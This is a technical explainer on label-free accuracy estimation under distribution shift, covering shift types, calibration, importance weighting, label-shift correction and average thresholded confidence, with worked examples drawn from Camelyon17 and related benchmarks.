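# Estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels

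## What is being estimated, and from what data

Label-free accuracy estimation, also called out-of-distribution performance prediction, is the problem of predicting how often a trained classifier is right on unlabeled data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, which give the correct class for each input. Labels for new data are often missing or expensive, and accuracy measured on older data may no longer hold.

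### A tumor classifier at a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a widely used test case from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets in which the data change between training and use. It consists of 96-by-96-pixel patches cut from microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The classifier must predict whether the middle of a patch contains tumor. Three hospitals supply the training data, and the other two are held out.

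Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained a standard image network on the three hospitals. It was right on 96.6% of 33,560 fresh validation patches from those hospitals, but its accuracy at the two unseen hospitals was 78.7% and 67.3%. Half of the patches show tumor, so random guessing would score 50%. The error rate at the worse hospital was nearly ten times the rate on the validation patches.

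The lower accuracy at the new hospital seems to come from the change of hospital rather than from tissue that is harder to classify. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into their baseline model's training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They also trained the baseline ten times, varying only the random seed. Accuracy at the test hospital averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and they found no reliable way to use the training and validation data to identify the runs that did well there.

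All these figures depend on the benchmark's labels for the unseen hospitals. A hospital that has just installed such a model has many slides but few labels. The original Camelyon17 collection illustrates the imbalance, with tumor annotations on 50 of its 1,000 slides.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set out the task in the form that most later work follows. The estimator receives a fixed classifier f, labeled validation data that f did not train on, and unlabeled inputs from the new setting. It returns one number, an estimate of

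accuracy = the probability that f(x) = y, for a random pair (x, y) from the new setting,

where x is the input, y its correct label and f(x) the class that f gives the highest probability. The probabilities with which pairs (x, y) turn up in the old setting make up the source distribution, P_S. Those of the new setting make up the target distribution, P_T. In the example the source distribution is tissue from the three training hospitals and the target distribution is tissue from the new one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still poses the problem with the same three ingredients. The result is an estimate and carries no proof, unlike the output of the accept-or-reject methods of learning theory.

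Unlabeled target inputs reveal P_T(x), which inputs occur and how often. Accuracy also depends on P_T(y | x), the probability of each label given an input, but the target data contain no direct evidence about that probability. Every label-free estimator therefore relies on an assumption about how source and target differ, and no assumption suits every kind of shift.

### Four kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same: P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x). For example, a new laboratory may stain its slides a darker purple, but a pathologist would give any particular patch the same label wherever it came from. Garg and colleagues also require that every input possible at the target be possible at the source. A stain darker than any in the training data violates this condition, and the source labels then provide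 no direct evidence about the new patches.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not: P_S(x | y) = P_T(x | y). For example, one patch in ten might show tumor at a general hospital and three in ten at a cancer center, while tumor tissue looks the same at both. Camelyon17 has no such difference in class frequencies, because its makers balanced the classes at every hospital.

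Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). If one hospital's pathologists count a tiny cluster of stray cancer cells as tumor and another's do not, the same patch has different correct labels at the two hospitals. A classifier can produce the same outputs at both and still be less accurate at the second.

In subpopulation shift, the data consist of groups, and the groups change in frequency or new ones appear. Koh and colleagues mention a cancer subtype that is rare in one context and more common in another. A classifier with 97% accuracy on the common subtype and 60% on the rare one has an overall accuracy of about 95% when the rare subtype makes up 5% of the data, and 78.5% when it makes up half. Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" only for groups that the training data already contain, and classify unseen groups as "domain generalization". Garg and colleagues test both cases and call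 the unseen groups "novel subpopulations".

Real shifts mix these kinds of shift. In Camelyon17, staining appears to be the main difference between hospitals, but *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) shows that their patients also differ in cancer stage, which changes the shape of the cells. The person who needs the estimate usually cannot tell which kinds are present. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data.

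Much of the damage comes from spurious features, which correlate with the label in the source data but do not determine it. Stain color is one in Camelyon17. Within the training hospitals, tumor patches and normal patches differ in average color, so a model can be fairly accurate by setting a cutoff on color, but that cutoff is wrong for a hospital with different stains. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten estimation methods on 29 shifted datasets, gives another example. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the training images with blond hair are mostly of women, and models trained on them tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

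### Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

Many label-free estimators start from the classifier's own probabilities. A neural network produces one raw score per class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

If the model's scores are 2 for tumor and 0 for normal, the probability of tumor is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. The model's confidence in its prediction is the largest class probability, which here is the probability of tumor.

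A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 570 are right, and 400 at confidence 0.80, of which 280 are right. The gaps are 0 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. This estimate depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns, so small differences between studies mean little.

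If a model is calibrated on a dataset, its average confidence on that dataset equals its accuracy. In the example just given, average confidence is 89% and accuracy is 85%, so the model is miscalibrated by 4 percentage points. If a model stayed calibrated on the target data, we could estimate its accuracy there without labels by averaging its confidence.

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a miscalibrated model. It divides every raw score by one positive number T before the softmax, with T chosen so that the probabilities fit the labeled validation data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them less even. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.88, which falls to 0.73 at T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy do too. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks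 are often overconfident and that temperature scaling works well on data from the source distribution. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites this finding alongside a 2019 report by Ovadia and colleagues that such corrections fall short once the data shift.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a two-class model's winning score always exceeds the other by 4, which gives a confidence of 98%. The model is right 98% of the time on source data, so fitting the temperature on source validation data gives T = 1. At the new hospital, the color cue still produces a margin of 4, but it is now often wrong, and accuracy is 67%. Lowering the confidence to 67% would take a temperature of about 5.6. That number can't be found from the source data, and computing it from the target inputs requires knowing the model's accuracy on them, which is the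 quantity being estimated.

A model calibrated on its source data can be poorly calibrated on shifted data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a digit classifier, calibrated on its source data, whose calibration error was about 1.5% on that data and 16.2% on another collection of handwritten digits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling barely changed a satellite-image model's calibration error on cloudy pictures, moving it from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested recent image models on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of a standard photograph test set, and found that correction methods fitted on the original data left calibration worse than no correction. In a study of chest X-rays, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), the temperature fitted on one dataset was below 1. Applying it to another dataset improved the average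 calibration error slightly at best, and raised confidence in wrong predictions for every model and disease tested.

Calibrating a model on source data can still help when estimating its accuracy. Garg and colleagues used average confidence as the estimate, with and without a temperature fitted on source data, and the temperature helped in every group of datasets they tested. On re-collected and redrawn versions of the ImageNet photographs, the estimate's average error fell from 18 percentage points to 6. On photographs of animal subtypes absent from training, it fell from 36 points to 26, which is still far too large to act on. Fitting the temperature is worth the small effort, but it does not make average confidence on target data a reliable measure of accuracy.

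### Scoring the estimators

To test an estimator, researchers run it on labeled target data without showing it the labels, then compare its estimate with the accuracy computed from those labels. They mostly use two measures for this comparison.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, ignores the values and asks only whether the estimates put models or datasets in the right order. For n models, with dᵢ the difference between model i's rank by estimate and its rank by true accuracy,

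ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

It runs from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the exact reverse. Three invented models and two invented estimators show how far the measures can part ways:

| | True accuracy | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 90% | 73% |
| Model 2 | 72% | 92% | 72% |
| Model 3 | 74% | 94% | 71% |
| MAE | | 20 points | 2 points |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |

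Estimator A ranks the three models correctly but overestimates each one's accuracy by 20 points. A hospital that only wants the best of the three should use it, but it would badly mislead a hospital that requires 85% accuracy before deploying a model, because all three estimates meet that threshold and none of the true accuracies do. Estimator B correctly places all three models below 85% but ranks the worst one first.

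Yu and colleagues evaluate methods by rank correlation, partly because many methods produce only a score that should rise with accuracy, not a percentage. They prefer it to R², the usual measure of how closely points follow a straight line, because R² is the same whether the line slopes up or down. One method in their tests reached an R² of 0.88 on a set of paintings while its rank correlation was −0.91. Garg and colleagues hold the model fixed and average the error over many target datasets, whereas Yu and colleagues hold the dataset fixed and compare many models on it, so a good result in one design does not imply a good result in the other.

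In MAE, an accuracy estimate that is 10 points too high counts the same as one that is 10 points too low, though for a tumor classifier the overestimate is usually more dangerous.

### Neighboring tasks

Shift detection tests whether the new inputs come from a different distribution, which is not enough to determine the model's accuracy on them. When Koh and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they left out several datasets in which the data clearly changed but accuracy hardly fell, including one on recognizing objects seen from cars in different places. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs show no shift, because a pure concept shift changes how labels depend on inputs but leaves the distribution of inputs the same.

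Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs that look unlike the training data so that a person can check them. The share of inputs it flags may not match the model's error rate, because models also make mistakes on ordinary-looking inputs. For example, the CelebA models misclassify photographs of blond men, even though these don't look unusual. Some accuracy estimators also judge whether the model is right on each input and then average those judgments, but they are evaluated on the average.

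Unlike adaptation, which changes the model to do better on the target, estimation leaves f unchanged. Even a perfect estimate of 67% doesn't make the tumor classifier more accurate, but it helps in deciding whether to use the model, keep a pathologist in the loop, or pay for labels and retrain.

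## Deciding what to assume about the shift

With unlimited data, we could learn the exact source distribution and how often each input occurs at the target. Garg and colleagues asked whether this is enough to work out a classifier's target accuracy. It is enough only with a further assumption about the shift that determines the target's label probabilities, P_T(y | x).

### Why more unlabeled data does not help

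A quantity is identifiable if the available information leaves only one possible value for it. Garg and colleagues prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P_T(y | x).

One direction of the proof is short. If we know P_T(y | x), we can compute the error by averaging, over the target inputs, the probability that the label differs from f(x).

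For the other direction, suppose there are two classes and two versions of P_T(y | x), called p and p′, that both fit everything we know. Consider a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever p gives class 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and class 1 wherever p gives it a lower one. The classifier is more likely to be wrong on these inputs under p than under p′, so its total error is higher under p. The source data and the target inputs are the same in both cases, so no method can determine which error is the true one. For example, say the two versions differ only on half of a new hospital's patches, where the chance of tumor is 90% under p and 60% under p′. A classifier that calls all those patches normal is wrong on 90% of them under p and 60% under p′, so its overall error differs by 15 points.

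No estimator therefore works for every kind of shift, because any answer it gives here is wrong for at least one of the two targets. This limit applies to Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). TDS learning, which backs its decisions to accept or reject a test set with proofs, also requires the source and target to share a labeling rule.

The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers. To estimate the accuracy of one particular classifier, it can be enough to assume something about that classifier instead of about all the labels. One option is to assume that it is calibrated on the target data, though unlabeled data can't confirm this.

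*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies methods that output a set of candidate labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a given probability in every class. Without target labels, these methods, like accuracy estimators, need a restriction on P_T(y | x) for their sets to be both valid and small enough to be useful.

### One dataset, two correct answers

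An example adapted from Garg and colleagues shows how widely the possible answers can differ. Each input is a single number x. In the source data, half the examples belong to class 0, whose inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The other half belong to class 1, whose inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. In the target data, 90% of the inputs come from the first distribution and 10% from the second. The classifier predicts class 1 whenever x is above 1.

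Under label shift, each bell curve still belongs to its own class, so 90% of the target examples are class 0. The classifier is wrong on the 2.3% of class 0 that lies above 1 and on the half of class 1 that lies below it:

0.9 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07.

Under covariate shift, the probability of class 1 given x is the same as at the source, 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The classifier's chance of error, averaged over the target inputs, is then 0.22. Its accuracy is therefore 78% under this assumption, compared with 93% under the other, even though the data are identical.

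The two assumptions imply different labels for the inputs in the middle. At x = 0.5, where the classifier predicts class 0, 73% of examples are class 1 under covariate shift, the same as in the source data. Under label shift, only 23% are, because class 1 has become rare.

Moving the cutoff changes the size and even the direction of the gap:

| Predict class 1 above | Source error | Target error, label shift | Target error, covariate shift |
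|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 26.1% | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| x = 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| x = 1 | 26.1% | 7.0% | 21.6% |

Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but with balanced source classes they coincide for a cutoff at 0. The appendix writes the difference between the errors as a sum of two terms with the same sign. The second term should have the opposite sign, so the two can cancel. With φ₁ and φ₂ for the two bell curves and h = φ₁φ₂/(φ₁ + φ₂), the corrected difference in this example is

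covariate-shift error − label-shift error = 0.8 × (area under h below the cutoff − area under h above it).

Since h is symmetric around 0, a cutoff at 0 makes the two areas equal. The mistake does not affect the corollary, which needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

### Weighting the source data under covariate shift

Once we have chosen an assumption, importance weighting turns it into an estimate. The method counts each labeled source example more or less heavily, so that the weighted examples resemble the target. Under covariate shift, the weight is the ratio of the input's frequencies:

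target error = average over source examples of w(x) × [1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0], with w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x).

Suppose 80% of the source patches are pale and 20% are dark, and a model is wrong on 5% of the pale ones and 30% of the dark ones. Its source error is 10%. At the target, 40% are pale and 60% dark, so pale patches get a weight of 0.5 and dark patches a weight of 3. The estimated target error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.30, or 20%.

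*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the covariate shift assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, which used importance weights to train models. Sugiyama and colleagues applied the weights to validation data in 2007. For images, nobody knows P_S(x) or P_T(x), so the ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x) has to be estimated, often by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input that this classifier assigns to the target with probability d gets the weight d/(1 − d).

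Weighting source examples cannot make up for a kind of input that the source lacks. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. If it contained a few women, they could be given more weight, but it contains none. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when part of the target lies outside the source's support (the set of examples that can occur in the source), the weighted average loss is lower than the true one for every classifier, provided the loss is always above zero. For plain error counts, the weighted figure is too low whenever the model makes any mistakes in the missing region.

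Suppose 30% of a new hospital's patches have a stain that no source hospital uses. The model is wrong on half of those and on 10% of the rest, so its true error is 22%. Exact weights would give an estimate of 7%, because the unseen stain contributes nothing to the sum. Rescaling the weights to average one would give 10%. Both estimates are far too low. Fang and colleagues propose treating the part of the target data that the source doesn't cover separately, but their method needs some labeled target data.

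**Large weights.** If a kind of input is rare at the source and common at the target, the estimate can depend heavily on a few labels. For example, if ten of 1,000 validation examples have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of about 0.5, those ten carry half of the total weight, and a single mistake among them moves the estimated error by 5 percentage points. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 40 here.

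*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that finite-sample guarantees for weighted methods require the average squared weight to be finite, which often fails in practice. Even a finite average can be far too large. If source and target are normal distributions with the same spread and means δ standard deviations apart, the average squared weight is e^(δ²). This is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and about 8,100 for a shift of three, which would make 10,000 weighted validation examples roughly as informative as one unweighted example. A shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 independent features has the same effect as a shift of three in one feature, so weighting on raw images is rarely practical. Capping the weights, or raising them to a power below one as Shimodaira did in training, makes the estimate more stable but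 biased.

Another option is to compute the weights from a summary of the input. Garg and colleagues show that this is valid if the summary contains everything in the input that bears on the label and the label's probability given the summary stays the same. As a baseline, they tested weights based on the model's confidence after temperature scaling. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points on re-collected and redrawn ImageNet photographs, and by an average of between 22 and 32 points on four datasets of animals and objects whose subtypes were absent from training. A model can be as confident on an unfamiliar subtype as on a familiar one and still misclassify it more often, and weights based on confidence cannot correct for that.

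### Estimating the class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift the weight depends only on the class:

target error = average over source examples of w(y) × [1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0], with w(y) = P_T(y)/P_S(y).

Equivalently, one measures the error rate within each class at the source and averages these rates, weighting them by the target's class frequencies. Those frequencies are unknown, but under label shift one can estimate them from the model's predictions on the target data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts from the observation that a fixed model's predictions on examples of a given class have the same distribution at the source and the target. If the model flags 80% of pneumonia scans at the source, it will also flag 80% of them at the target.

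Suppose the model also flags 5% of healthy scans, and pneumonia makes up 10% of the source. Its source error is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 6.5%. At the target it flags 20% of all scans. The share q of scans with pneumonia must then satisfy

0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.20,

which gives q = 0.20. The estimated target error is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 8%.

With more classes, the single equation becomes a system. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the model puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let μ be the vector of shares of target examples that the model puts in each class. The class weights are w = C⁻¹μ. The model need not be accurate or calibrated, but the source must contain every class that occurs at the target, and C must be invertible. C is not invertible if the model cannot distinguish two classes.

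A weak model makes the estimate unstable. If the model flagged 30% of pneumonia scans and 25% of healthy ones, a one-point error in the flagged share would move the estimate of q by 20 points. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that also grows as C gets closer to having no inverse.

The main alternative, from Saerens and colleagues, uses the model's probabilities. It starts with a guess at the target's class frequencies, rescales each predicted probability by the ratio of target to source frequency, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that this method has usually beaten the confusion matrix in earlier comparisons, provided the model is first calibrated well. The Saerens method needs the probability of every class to be right, which is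 a stronger condition than having the right confidence in the top class. The 2026 paper's own method relies mainly on the top class and did better than the Saerens method on two small image collections, but only in tests constructed so that label shift held.

Each of these methods returns an answer even when the shift is not a label shift. In the pneumonia example, any flagged share between 5% and 80% gives a possible value of q. Darker images from a new scanner could raise the flagged share to 20% without changing how many patients have pneumonia, and the equation would still return q = 0.20.

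### Questions about how the data arose

Choosing between the assumptions requires knowing where the data came from. A useful first question is whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak produces label shift: it changes how many people have pneumonia but not what pneumonia looks like on a scan. Lipton and colleagues point out that covariate shift would be a poor assumption here, because a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the inputs help cause the outcome.

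The right assumption also depends on how the source examples were selected. Dockès and colleagues simulate predicting a tumor's volume from a CT scan taken with a contrast agent. If the researchers discard noisy images, selection depends only on the image, so the shift is a covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose of the agent are less likely to enter the dataset, the relation between image and volume changes, and weighting on the image alone gives the wrong answer. In that simulation, weighting on the dose as well as the image would fix this, but only if both hospitals record the dose.

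Evaluators should also check for concept shift, which can come from different grading scales or less experienced annotators. *Causality matters in medical imaging* finds no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or reannotating some of the data. The paper also describes diseases that look different in different populations. Either problem violates both the covariate shift and label shift assumptions.

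When both the class frequencies and the inputs' appearance may have changed, assuming that only the labels and a few features changed sometimes works. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that the target distribution can still be identifiable under this assumption if the remaining features differ enough between classes.

Statistical tests can rule out some of these explanations. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) first tests whether the data have shifted, then estimates the target's class frequencies, adjusts for them and tests again. If the difference disappears, the procedure attributes the shift to class frequencies alone. If it persists, the appearance of the images must have changed. The first conclusion is less safe, because in the two-Gaussian example adjusting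 the class frequencies removes the difference completely, but covariate shift fits the same data just as well.

The last question is whether the world changed or only the way the data were recorded. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them are about to leave. It can also fall because the data pipeline fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, in which case their risk of leaving is unchanged.

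They simulated both causes and compared three estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the rarer class that runs from 0 to 1. One assumed no change, and another used importance weighting. The third, optimal transport, matches each new record to a similar labeled one and borrows its label, which suits a recording fault. The average errors were:

| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
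|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each correction worked when the shift had the cause it assumes, and was worse than no correction when the shift had the other cause. When both causes were present, neither correction did better than assuming that nothing had changed.

To handle the mixture, Leest and colleagues use the pipeline's records, such as a flag for each failed match. They reproduce the fault on old labeled data, then weight those data by features the fault did not affect. In tests on twelve tabular datasets with simulated missing values, their method's estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. The method was given the correct diagnosis of every fault in these tests, and its estimates got worse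 when some faults went unidentified. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, it also missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. That fall was in the real data before any faults were simulated, and its cause is unknown.

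## Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Confidence-based estimators assume that a classifier's confidence relates to its mistakes on the target data much as it did on the source data. They don't require a choice between covariate shift and label shift, and they need only one trained model and one pass over the target inputs.

### Average confidence and the difference of confidences

The simplest estimator is average confidence. With c(x) for the model's confidence in its prediction on input x,

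estimated accuracy = average of c(x) over the target inputs.

The estimate is too high if the model is overconfident on the target data.

The difference of confidences corrects for the overconfidence that the model already shows on source data:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

Suppose a model has a source accuracy of 92%, an average source confidence of 95% and an average target confidence of 85%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 85%. The difference of confidences gives 92 − (95 − 85), or 82%. This second estimate is correct if accuracy falls by one point for each point that average confidence falls.

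*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory and colleagues, 2021) found that a model's average confidence overestimated its accuracy, but that the change in average confidence between datasets was a useful guide to the change in accuracy. The paper therefore proposed using this difference to estimate accuracy on shifted data. It also fitted a regression to the difference, which requires labeled target datasets.

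Temperature scaling makes the two methods give similar estimates, because once average source confidence matches source accuracy, there is almost nothing left for the difference of confidences to correct. In Garg and colleagues' tests on re-collected and redrawn versions of ImageNet photographs, the mean absolute error of the difference of confidences was 10 points lower than that of average confidence before temperature scaling, but only 0.3 points lower afterwards.

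Garg and colleagues mix up accuracy and error in their written formulas for these two baselines. They call average confidence an estimate of the error, and they add the change in confidence to the source error, so a less confident model would get a lower estimated error. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, give both formulas with the correct signs and report errors similar in size to Garg and colleagues', so the mistake probably affects only the text.

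### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts predictions instead of averaging their confidence. It treats a prediction as right if its score is above a threshold and as wrong if its score is below. The procedure is:

1. Choose a score s(x) that is higher when the model is surer of its prediction.
2. Count the model's mistakes on n labeled validation examples. Call the number k.
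3. Sort the validation examples by score and place the threshold t between the k-th and the (k+1)-th lowest. The share of examples above t then equals the validation accuracy.
4. Estimate target accuracy as the share of target inputs with s(x) > t.

Garg and colleagues tried two scores, the confidence itself and negative entropy. Negative entropy is the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ over all classes, so it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. For example, the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second counts as less certain. With two classes, both scores rank the inputs the same way and give the same estimate.

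ATC depends only on the order of the inputs' confidence scores, so temperature scaling has no effect on it when there are two classes. With more classes, temperature scaling can change the order. For example, two inputs with logits of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8.2, 8.2) have confidences of 0.73 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.55 at a temperature of 2.

Here is the method applied to ten validation examples and ten target inputs, all invented, with confidence as the score:

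| Validation confidence | Validation prediction | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | right | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.92 |
| 0.96 | right | 0.88 |
| 0.93 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 0.91 | right | 0.76 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.67 |
| 0.74 | right | 0.64 |
| 0.62 | wrong | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | right | 0.51 |

The model makes two mistakes on the validation examples, so the threshold must lie between 0.62 and 0.74. Six of the ten target inputs are above the midpoint, 0.68, so ATC's estimate is 60%. Average confidence gives 77%, and the difference of confidences gives 80 − (85 − 77), or 72%.

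Any threshold between 0.62 and 0.74 fits the validation data equally well, but a threshold of 0.63 would raise the estimate to 80%. More validation data narrow this range. Garg and colleagues prove that with n validation examples, ATC's estimate for fresh source data is within 2√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is about 3 points for 10,000 examples and 95% probability, and it does not cover shifted data.

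The threshold does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. In the table, the mistake at 0.93 lies above it and the correct prediction at 0.55 lies below, and these two miscounts cancel. On any dataset,

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share wrong but above t − share right but below t.

ATC's estimate is therefore correct on the target data if the two kinds of miscount still cancel there. Suppose later labels show that the model was wrong on the target inputs at 0.92, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.51. Its accuracy was then 60%, as ATC estimated. If the model was also wrong on the inputs at 0.95 and 0.88, its accuracy was 40%, but ATC's estimate would still be 60%.

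### The 2022 experiments

Garg and colleagues tested each model on many target datasets. For ImageNet these were 95 corrupted versions (19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths), three re-collected test sets and a set of sketches. They also used the four BREEDS datasets, which group ImageNet's classes into broad categories and can hold back some subtypes of each category from training. From *WILDS* they took satellite images, microscope images of cells, and text. The image models in the table below are DenseNet-121 networks, the review model is DistilBERT, and the errors are averages over four random seeds. All figures are MAE in percentage points, after temperature scaling:

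| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC, confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected and sketched | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Cell images, new experiments | 4.84 | 5.98 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
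| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 10.46 | 10.14 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, same subtypes | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.24 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.87 | 29.31 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

ATC beat both simpler methods in every row. Its lowest error, 0.80 points, comes from only four target datasets. In a similar test with a different network (ResNet-50), Lu and colleagues measured an error of 2.6 points for ATC and 7.4 for the difference of confidences. ATC was again more accurate, but an error below one point is not typical.

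Confidence did better than negative entropy on corrupted ImageNet in both studies, but negative entropy did better on new subtypes. Temperature scaling usually helped ATC, but it raised the error of the negative-entropy version on corrupted ImageNet from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11 to 20 percentage points on new subtypes in Living-17 and Nonliving-26, which is too large an error for most deployment decisions. Some individual shifts were worse than the average. In Lu and colleagues' plots for Nonliving-26, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% on some shifts where the model was wrong on nearly every input.

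### Why a threshold can survive a shift

Garg and colleagues use a problem with two classes and two features to explain why ATC works. One feature is invariant, meaning that its sign always matches the class. The other is spurious and equals 1 or −1. Its sign usually matches the class in the source data, but may match it less often in the target data.

Suppose the invariant feature takes values evenly between 1 and 5 in class 1, and between −5 and −1 in class 0. The spurious feature points to the right class for 90% of source examples. The model computes

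3 × invariant feature + 6 × spurious feature

and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive. The further the sum is from zero, the higher the confidence. The two classes mirror each other, so it is enough to follow class 1.

When the spurious feature points the right way, the sum is at least 9, so the model is always right and more than 99.9% confident. When the feature points the wrong way, the sum is negative and the model is wrong for invariant values between 1 and 2, a quarter of the range. The model's source error is therefore 10% × 25%, or 2.5%.

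ATC sets its threshold so that 2.5% of source examples have confidence below it, which gives a threshold of 0.82. The lowest confidences all belong to misled examples (those whose spurious feature points the wrong way). The examples below the threshold are the misled ones with invariant values between 1.5 and 2.5. They make up a quarter of the misled group, but the model gets only half of them wrong.

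Now suppose the spurious feature misleads the model on 60% of target examples. The true accuracy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 85%. ATC's estimate is also 85%, because its miscounts cancel within the misled group and there are none outside it. Average confidence gives 93% and the difference of confidences gives 92%. Both are too high because the model is overconfident on misled examples, and there are now more of them.

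Garg and colleagues prove that this works for any linear classifier that gives the invariant feature a positive weight. If the classifier also relies on the spurious feature, as here, ATC's accuracy estimate is off by at most √(log(8/δ)/(n(1 − p))) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of validation examples and p is the share of source examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With 10,000 validation examples and p = 0.9, the bound is about 7 percentage points at 95% probability. The bound loosens as p grows because only the examples on which the spurious feature disagrees with the label help set the threshold.

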